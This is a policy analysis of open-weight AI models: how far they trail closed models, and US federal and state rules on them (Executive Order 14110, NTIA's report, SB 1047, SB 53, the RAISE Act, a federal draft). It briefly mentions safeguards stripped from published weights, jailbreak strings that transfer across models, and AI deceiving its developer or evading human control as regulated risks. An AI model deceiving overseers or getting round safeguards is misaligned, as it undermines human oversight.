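Epoch AI found that open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, before Kimi K3. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and counted back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples. That test is generous, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher. The gap in scores averaged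 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

The US government has its own figures from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI takes one new model at a time and asks which earlier American model it resembles. It runs tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, then puts the results on a single scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Its findings on Chinese open models run as follows:

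- **Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025).** CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026).** It was eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, though cheaper to run than the American comparison model on five of seven benchmarks.
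- **GLM-5.2 (July 2026).** CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open model at its release in June. Overall it was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The change from eight months to six may partly reflect noise rather than quick progress. CAISI's July report lists scores for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on seven tests outside cybersecurity, and the two models are within each other's margins of error on all seven. When the frontier moves in jumps, a small difference in score can produce a difference of months.

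In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models at 54 on the Intelligence Index, 6 points below GPT-5.5. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) converted such scores into a time lag behind closed models in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, 9 points higher.

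Scores on the Artificial Analysis index can't be compared across versions. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was one of the models that scored 54 in April. The newer and more capable K3.1 Pro scored only 46 in November because Artificial Analysis had switched to a new version with different tests.

The choice of tests probably explains more of the disagreement than the statistics do. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the test questions may end up in the model's training data. Epoch AI acknowledges that these problems may make its estimate of the lag too low.

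GLM-5.2 also compared better with Anthropic's models on a public science test than on CAISI's private tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91%, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on its private software test. Nearly all the models scored above 95% on public mathematics tests, so those tests could not distinguish between them.

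Kimi K3's results varied just as much by subject. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that it came second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. In cybersecurity, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI gave K3 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41, according to TechInformed. The assessment used few tests, so its overall estimate for K3 is quite uncertain. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model at least four months behind overall and probably six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

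Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity alone are fairly close together. In July, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, with the longer lag on extended attacks against simulated networks. It said the gap had narrowed from a previous six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

Closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, so comparing only released models understates their lead. However, CAISI's scores may overstate the practical gap for someone planning a cyberattack. CAISI tested the closed models in its capability comparisons with their system-level safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards.

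## The 2023 executive order and the Commerce Department's report on open weights

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used three of these measures. It defined the models of concern by parameter count and capability, but used training compute to determine when companies had to report. The order did not restrict the publication of weights, but gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study the question and advise the president.

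### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The order's term for the models of concern was "dual-use foundation model". Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), such a model had to meet five conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- The training generally used self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw material, for example by predicting the next word, without labels written by people.
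- It had "at least tens of billions of parameters".
- It was applicable in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such risks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

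Nearly every large language model is trained on broad data using self-supervision and has many uses, so only parameter count and capability could meaningfully distinguish one model from another.

On paper, the capability test suited open models well. It covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards. It also covered a model that someone could easily make dangerous, and anyone with the weights can try to do that by fine-tuning. But the order did not say what score counted as a high level of performance, or how much work a modification could take and still count as easy.

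The parameter count was easier to apply but not much more precise. Read literally, "tens of billions" means at least 20 billion, but NTIA, the Commerce office that carried out the study, treated it as 10 billion. The order also did not distinguish total from active parameters. The word "contains" suggests the total, which would make gpt-oss-120b easily large enough, though it would be too small if only active parameters counted.

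In practice, NTIA seems to have used size to decide which models were dual-use foundation models. It counted Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B without citing any test that showed either to be good at a dangerous task. It also concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave people seeking such weapons more help than the internet did. NTIA recognized that a size limit quickly goes out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small for the definition, beat Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

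### The reporting thresholds

The duty to report relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them from theft, and how the models did in safety tests. The Commerce Department was to decide which models this covered. Until it did, the order set two thresholds:

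- more than 10^26 operations of training compute for any model
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, a cluster that size could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

A compute trigger has a practical advantage over a capability trigger because a company can work out its compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

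The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because specialised biological models can be small. By the 6ND formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would cross it after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training data. But NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. One with 500 million would need about 33 trillion tokens, so it could fall below even the lower threshold.

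A model could meet the definition's parameter requirement without reaching the compute threshold that applied to it, and vice versa. Llama 3.1 405B has far more parameters than the definition required, but its training compute was less than half the general threshold. A biological model with 7 billion parameters could cross the lower threshold and still be too small for the definition. The leading open models had probably not reached 10^26 operations by late 2026, so the general threshold would not have covered any of them.

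In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed to put the reporting requirement into regulations (BIS 2024). Companies above the thresholds would have had to report every quarter, according to the AI policy database AGORA's entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule was still a proposal in November 2024.

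### The request for comments

In Section 4.6 of the order, on open weights, Biden acknowledged that publishing weights could greatly benefit innovation but could also endanger security, for example by letting users remove a model's protections. He called for a public consultation, which Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, announced in the Department of Commerce's *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models*. Davidson also said that their accessibility made these models both useful and risky.

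NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024 as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. It asked how to define "widely available", and whether to set a level of distribution, such as 10,000 or a million entities. It also asked how long open models took to match closed ones, whether anyone could regain control of published weights, what platforms such as Hugging Face should do, and whether 10^26 operations would remain a useful threshold in the long term.

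NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. It counted a model as open if its weights had been "released openly to the public", by download or otherwise, and did not set a minimum level of distribution. This definition plainly covers Llama 2, but it is less clear whether it would cover the original LLaMA, which became public only through a leak.

### Two papers on the risk

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They gave three main reasons. Such models might help people build weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Publication would probably help attackers more than defenders, because attackers could remove safeguards at once, while defenders would struggle to find and fix flaws and get every user to update.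 Developers could also provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers special access or releasing a model in stages.

Some of their evidence was about openness itself. Users could switch off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, by deleting one line of code. Researchers had used open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Published models were also cheap to use. Seger and colleagues estimated that training Llama 2 70B cost at least $1.7 million, but that using it to answer a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents.

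There was less evidence of extreme danger, and much of it came from closed models. In one test before GPT-4's release, a tester used the model to devise a new molecule and order it for home delivery. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. They were forecasting those risks, and wanted governments to prepare with measures such as licensing and liability law.

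Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that most such work had not shown what openness added to the danger. They examined seven studies of misuse, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, and found the analysis incomplete in six, but added that this did not necessarily make those studies wrong. They also cited two 2024 studies which found that language models gave people little more information for a biological attack than the internet did. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

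The papers disagree less than they seem to, because Seger and colleagues were writing mainly about future models and Kapoor and colleagues about the evidence on existing ones. Both accepted that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. They disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is weak. A government that waits for proof of harm may get it from a model that it can no longer withdraw, while one that acts on a forecast gives up definite benefits to avoid a harm that may never happen.

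### How marginal risk works

Kapoor and colleagues applied a test of marginal risk, which compares an open model with closed models or with technology that people already have. Bommasani and others had proposed the test in a policy brief that *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises.

In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal gangs a year succeed at online fraud using search engines and ordinary software. A new closed model raises the number to 110, because some gangs get around its safeguards. Publishing the model's weights would raise it to 130. The marginal risk of publication is therefore 20 gangs a year, because the other 110 would succeed anyway. If a rival had already published an equally good model, the number would be about 130 whatever the developer did, so the marginal risk would be close to zero.

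NTIA used these comparisons in its own test. It counted a risk only if the risk was greater for open models than for closed models, smaller models, other technology, and models whose weights were already public.

Kapoor and colleagues divided the analysis into six steps and worked through two real cases: the use of AI to find flaws in software, and the creation of fake sexual images of real people.

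| Step | Finding software flaws | Fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the threat? | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| What is the risk without open models? | Attackers already use automated tools, some of them free | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| What defences exist? | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on home computers |
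| What have open models added? | No known successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images, including of specific people, with documented victims |
| How easy are new defences? | Fairly easy, since defenders can use the same models | Hard, though sites can remove models made for this purpose |
| What does the analysis assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People keep using models that are already public |
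| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The evidence of harm was clearest for generated images, but the order's definition did not cover the models people were using to make them. According to NTIA, those models had well under 10 billion parameters. A ban on publishing large models would not have stopped people from making the images.

Assessing marginal risk can miss harm that builds up as developers keep publishing better models. Suppose ten developers each publish a model slightly better than the last, and each model adds two gangs. Every release looks almost harmless compared with the one before, but together they add 20 gangs, as many as the single release in the example. NTIA partly anticipated this, warning that the existence of one unsafe model did not make it wise to publish another. But its own test compares each new model with those already public. Kapoor and colleagues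 acknowledged that their framework also does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Why NTIA did not recommend restrictions

NTIA considered three approaches:

| Approach | What it could involve | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict open weights | Bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release | Makes it harder for criminals and rival states to adapt powerful models | Slows research and may push developers abroad |
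| Monitor and prepare to act | Audits, testing and agreed warning signs | Allows targeted action later | Costs the government money and burdens companies |
| Accept or promote openness | No intervention, or subsidies and government purchasing | Burdens developers least | Leaves the government less able to spot or reduce risks |

It chose to monitor. The evidence, it concluded, was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

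NTIA thought, as Frank does, that information might not be the main obstacle to making weapons. It thought the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear and probably greatest in phishing. It also doubted that American restrictions would work alone, because the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing capable models. Restrictions would also make the risks of open models harder to understand, since researchers learn about them partly by studying the models.

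The hardest problem for this approach was that most of the evidence came from models developers had already released. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model was out.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA treated closed models as an early warning. If the best closed model could do something dangerous, open models would probably be able to do it within months or years. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and based a three-step plan on it.

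The government would first collect evidence by testing leading closed models, supporting outside research and, if necessary, compelling companies to disclose information. For each risk, it would choose indicators, decide in advance what level would be worrying, and list possible responses.

It would then evaluate the evidence by measuring the runway and comparing the indicators with those levels. NTIA regarded parameters and compute as rough first filters and listed eight other factors, including training data, number of users and test performance.

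If the risks of openness clearly outweighed the benefits, the government would act. It could restrict the weights, or it could intervene elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials or improving spam filters.

An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. NTIA's two indicators were how much expertise a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials were to get. If making the weapon took a doctorate and the materials were lightly regulated, the government would do nothing. If a master's degree was enough and the materials were unregulated, it would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average adult could make the weapon even with heavily regulated materials, the only option in the table was to restrict the models. NTIA stressed that this was an illustration and that experts would have to set the real levels.

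The plan works only if the government can act in the time available, which the 2026 estimates put at roughly three to eight months. BIS took more than ten months just to propose a reporting rule that the president had ordered. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

### The revocation and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the definition, the interim thresholds and the instruction that led to the BIS proposal. The order had also called for NTIA's recommendations, which were never binding.

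The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), criticises Biden's order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It supports open models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, organisations can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics need access to weights for rigorous research. It also treats them as a foreign policy issue because the open models the world adopts could become global standards. Under the plan, whether to publish weights is "fundamentally up to the developer".

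The plan lists five actions in support of open models. Three would give researchers and start-ups better access to computing power and other resources, partly through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme. Another is a new national research strategy. Under the fifth, NTIA would encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. NTIA also ran the 2024 consultation, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

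The Action Plan was less of a reversal than its language suggests. NTIA had also declined to restrict open weights and praised the same research programme as a way to support them. The Action Plan's main change was to drop the option of restricting them later.

The plan did keep the idea of an early warning. According to the plan, dangers in the best American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. NTIA had similarly argued that dangers in closed models could preview those in open models. Under the plan, CAISI was to examine advanced American models for national security risks and assess the capabilities of rival countries' models.

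### How much of the monitoring took place

CAISI has carried out the most important measurement in NTIA's plan, at least for Chinese open models. In 2026 it estimated the runway by comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with earlier American models, whether or not it had NTIA's plan in mind.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. In the British and American test on Chrome in 2026, the strongest comparison models fully exploited about half the flaws, while Kimi K3 fully exploited none. The results support Seger and colleagues' forecast that dangerous capabilities would grow. They also suggest that defenders still had access to better tools, as Kapoor and colleagues had assumed, though that lead may last only months.

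Developers have produced some of the evidence that NTIA wanted before release. The best example is OpenAI's test of a deliberately misused gpt-oss-120b, though the company ran it voluntarily and on its own model. Such tests measure what a model can do, but not its marginal risk, which is how many more attacks would follow if its weights were public.

Compulsory reporting never went beyond the interim thresholds and the BIS proposal. The government also does not appear to have published the warning levels and matching responses that were central to NTIA's plan. The closest equivalent is the classified test of cyber capability in the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers submit their models for that test voluntarily.

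## State laws and the federal draft that set thresholds by compute and revenue

In February 2024, just over three months after Biden signed his order, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed a California safety law, SB 1047, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill would have required companies above the threshold to take care that their models were safe, while Biden's order had required them to report. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California and New York have since enacted milder laws with the same threshold, and two members of the House have drafted a federal version.

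None of these four texts exempts open-weight models. Each text's effect on them would depend mostly on what a developer must do before release and on who counts as the developer after someone else modifies the weights.

### What SB 1047 asked of developers

Under the bill's final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a "covered model" had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation.

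As computing got cheaper, the cost test would have become harder to meet than the compute test. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price per operation fell by a third, the same training run would cost about $93 million and the law would no longer cover the model, however capable it was.

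Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write and publish a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit. It would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general.

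SB 1047 was the only one of the four texts that, in its final form, could have stopped a developer from publishing a model. It would have prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This rule covered models offered through an API as well as downloadable ones, but it was harder to satisfy for open weights. The safety protocol had to address "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A company hosting its model could have cited its monitoring and its power to ban users, but a company publishing weights would have needed evidence that the model was acceptably safe even after others had modified it, such as OpenAI's test of a deliberately misused gpt-oss-120b.

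### Fine-tuned copies and the shutdown duty

A second company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. On the same assumptions about chips and prices, that much computing would cost about $42 million, so the $10 million test would have mattered only after prices had fallen by about three quarters. A company that did not meet both thresholds had none of a developer's duties, even if it published the fine-tuned model.

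Responsibility for cheaper modifications stayed largely with the original developer. Its duty of care extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Odd drafting makes the treatment of fine-tuned copies less clear. In July 2024, according to the law firm Foley (2024), derivatives included any copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Legislators later added the $10 million figure to this definition too, so a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

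That gap probably would not have protected the original developer. The attorney general could still have argued that the published model had "materially enabled" any harm caused by the cheap copy, and the safety protocol had to cover fine-tuning regardless of its cost.

The shutdown duty was narrower. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative "controlled by a developer". A company that published its weights had to be able to shut down the model on its own servers, but not copies on other people's machines. The bill partly made up for this by regulating data centres. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and be able to shut down whatever the customer was running. This could have applied to a downloaded model on a very large rented cluster, but not to one on a laptop.

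### The open-source objections and the veto

Many of the bill's opponents worried about its effect on open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. Meta and others argued that no company could take responsibility for what strangers did with published weights, so cautious companies would stop publishing them. Smaller firms feared that fine-tuning a large model would make them developers under the bill.

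According to a California State Senate analysis, the early text treated a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability would appear only after fine-tuning. Any sufficiently strong open model might meet that definition, since its developer cannot control how others fine-tune it.

Wiener answered some of these objections with amendments. One limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Another set the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations. A later analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the threshold did not yet include a dollar figure, so falling computing prices could eventually have brought small firms over it. The $10 million test added in August removed that risk. The August amendments also replaced the "reasonable assurance" required of developers with "reasonable care" and dropped a proposed new regulator, but kept an expert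 board with one seat reserved for the open-source community.

Enforcement also became milder. The attorney general could seek fines only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the remedy was a court order, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. A court order would have been much more useful before an open model's release than after it.

The amendments did not settle who should be responsible for harm from a model that someone else has cheaply modified. The argument for holding the original developer responsible is that it is the last party able to test the model before copies spread, and the bill excused it from harms that its release had not caused or materially enabled. The argument against is that "materially enabled" is vague, and developers would risk a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.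 I think the opponents were right that this would have discouraged some releases, although the bill was meant to discourage dangerous ones.

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". This suggests he wanted a broader law. But he also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, which suggests a narrower one. The message did not mention open models.

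### SB 53 and the move to disclosure

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener had rewritten the bill around the findings of a state working group's report, which stressed transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, among its opponents.

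SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the cost test. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

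A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on it. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year. All revenue counts, so Meta would qualify on its advertising business alone. A start-up that had raised $2 billion and spent most of it on training would not qualify if it had sold very little.

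Publishing weights counts as deployment under the Act, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. Before or when releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report.

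Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it considers the results when deciding whether to deploy. It must cover the security of "unreleased model weights".

SB 53 has no waiting period, approval requirement or general ban on releasing a dangerous model. A large developer could disclose a serious risk and publish the weights on the same day without breaking the law, unless its own framework ruled that out. That exception gives a company some reason to write a vague framework, though customers, investors and employees can also read the document. SB 53 also does not require developers to shut down models, so the dispute over downloaded copies does not arise.

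After release, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. One kind of incident, unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury, is very unlikely to apply to open models because everyone is authorised to download their weights. The other kinds, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, apply equally to open and closed models.

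SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold and published it without a transparency report would break the law but would not face these penalties. According to the Act's preamble, models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, after hearing from the open-source community and others.

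### New York's RAISE Act, before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Mondaq, a developer was large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. That version also covered some models made by distillation, if their compute cost more than $5 million.

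Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and those changes became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces almost all of the original. It drops the prohibition on release and the distillation clause, and most of its wording now matches SB 53, including the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

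Both deletions matter for open models. Without the distillation clause, a company can use a frontier model's outputs to train a much smaller model of similar ability and publish it with no duties under the Act, as long as its own training stays below 10^26 operations. Because the Act now uses revenue instead of spending, the well-funded start-up in the California example has only the basic duties, whereas the original Act would have treated it as large.

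What a developer must publish before releasing weights is the same as in California. New York is stricter in a few other ways:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the cost of running the state's AI office.
- The office can add further reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

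The Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A company that hosts its model could try to stay out of the state by blocking users there, but this isn't possible once the weights are published, because anyone in New York can download and run them.

A New York business that only runs a downloaded model should not have to register, because the registration requirement applies to large frontier developers. However, the carelessly drafted penalty clause imposes $1,000 a day on "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" without a current filing, and the Act never defines a large frontier model. A court would probably not extend the clause to ordinary users, because it refers to filings that the section requires.

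The Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, but New York has started to prepare. The state's AI office got its first full-time employee in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The amended Act contains no such duty, and adding one would probably require new legislation. It would also revive the question Wiener had to answer about copies outside the developer's control.

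The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as a measure on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

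### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would apply a similar system nationwide. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, again including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it has two revenue thresholds. A frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and a large frontier developer more than $500 million. Both figures include affiliates' revenue.

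The draft's lower revenue threshold would exempt some companies that California and New York cover. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could train a model above the compute threshold and publish the weights without having to produce even a basic transparency report. Companies between the two revenue thresholds would be worse off than in California, because the draft's fines for breaking its transparency rules apply to all frontier developers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

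The draft is the only one of the four texts that names the release of weights as an event in itself. It requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or one with a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how the model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. One of the draft's examples is "releasing a model weight". If a company offered a model through an API in March and published the same weights in September, it could argue under SB 53 and the RAISE Act that the March report was enough, because the September release was neither a new model nor a modified version of the old one. Under the draft, it would have to publish a second report if the release required a new risk assessment, which it probably would for a strong model. The Commerce Department could set criteria for deciding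 this.

Large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor, first within a year and then every six months. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The standard is that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which would allow an auditor to consider the benefits of openness. A bad audit would not by itself stop a release. The fines in the audit section are for failing to hire an auditor, give it access, file reports or keep records.

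The draft's definition of a critical safety incident would affect open models in ways the drafters may not have intended. It includes "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even if no one is harmed. Users routinely strip the safeguards from published weights, so the developer of an open model might have to file a report each time it learned of a new case. SB 53 avoids this because most of the incidents it defines involve actual harm, and the remaining one, a model deceiving its own developer, counts only if the deception shows a materially increased risk.

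The other definition concerns weapons. In assessing catastrophic risk, SB 53 disregards information that people can already get "from a source other than a foundation model". The draft counts only "assistance that is not publicly available", without ruling out foundation models as a public source. Under the draft, if one company had already published a model that gave dangerous help, a second could argue that the same help from its own model added no risk. The draft's test is close to NTIA's test of marginal risk and has the same weakness.

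### Preemption and the draft's status

The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported that a safety group criticized the plan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

It is unclear how much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive the federal draft. "Development" covers everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy, so the draft would seem to displace most of the duty to write and follow a safety framework. But states could still regulate activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including its distribution, so the rules on reporting incidents after release would probably stand. The transparency report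 requirement might or might not survive, because the report is due before or at deployment.

Publishing a model's weights is a form of deployment, and the draft leaves distribution to the states. A state might therefore lose the power to make a company plan for safety during training but keep the power to restrict publication of the finished open model.

The federal draft might also leave a large developer with no framework duty under state or federal law for up to a year. Preemption would begin on enactment, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. The federal transparency and audit rules would expire three years after enactment, so the gap could last as much as a third of that period.

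The draft has no legal force. In July 2026 House members introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit rules on developers of advanced AI, which matches the description of the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that has not passed both chambers will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

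### A small company republishes a large open model

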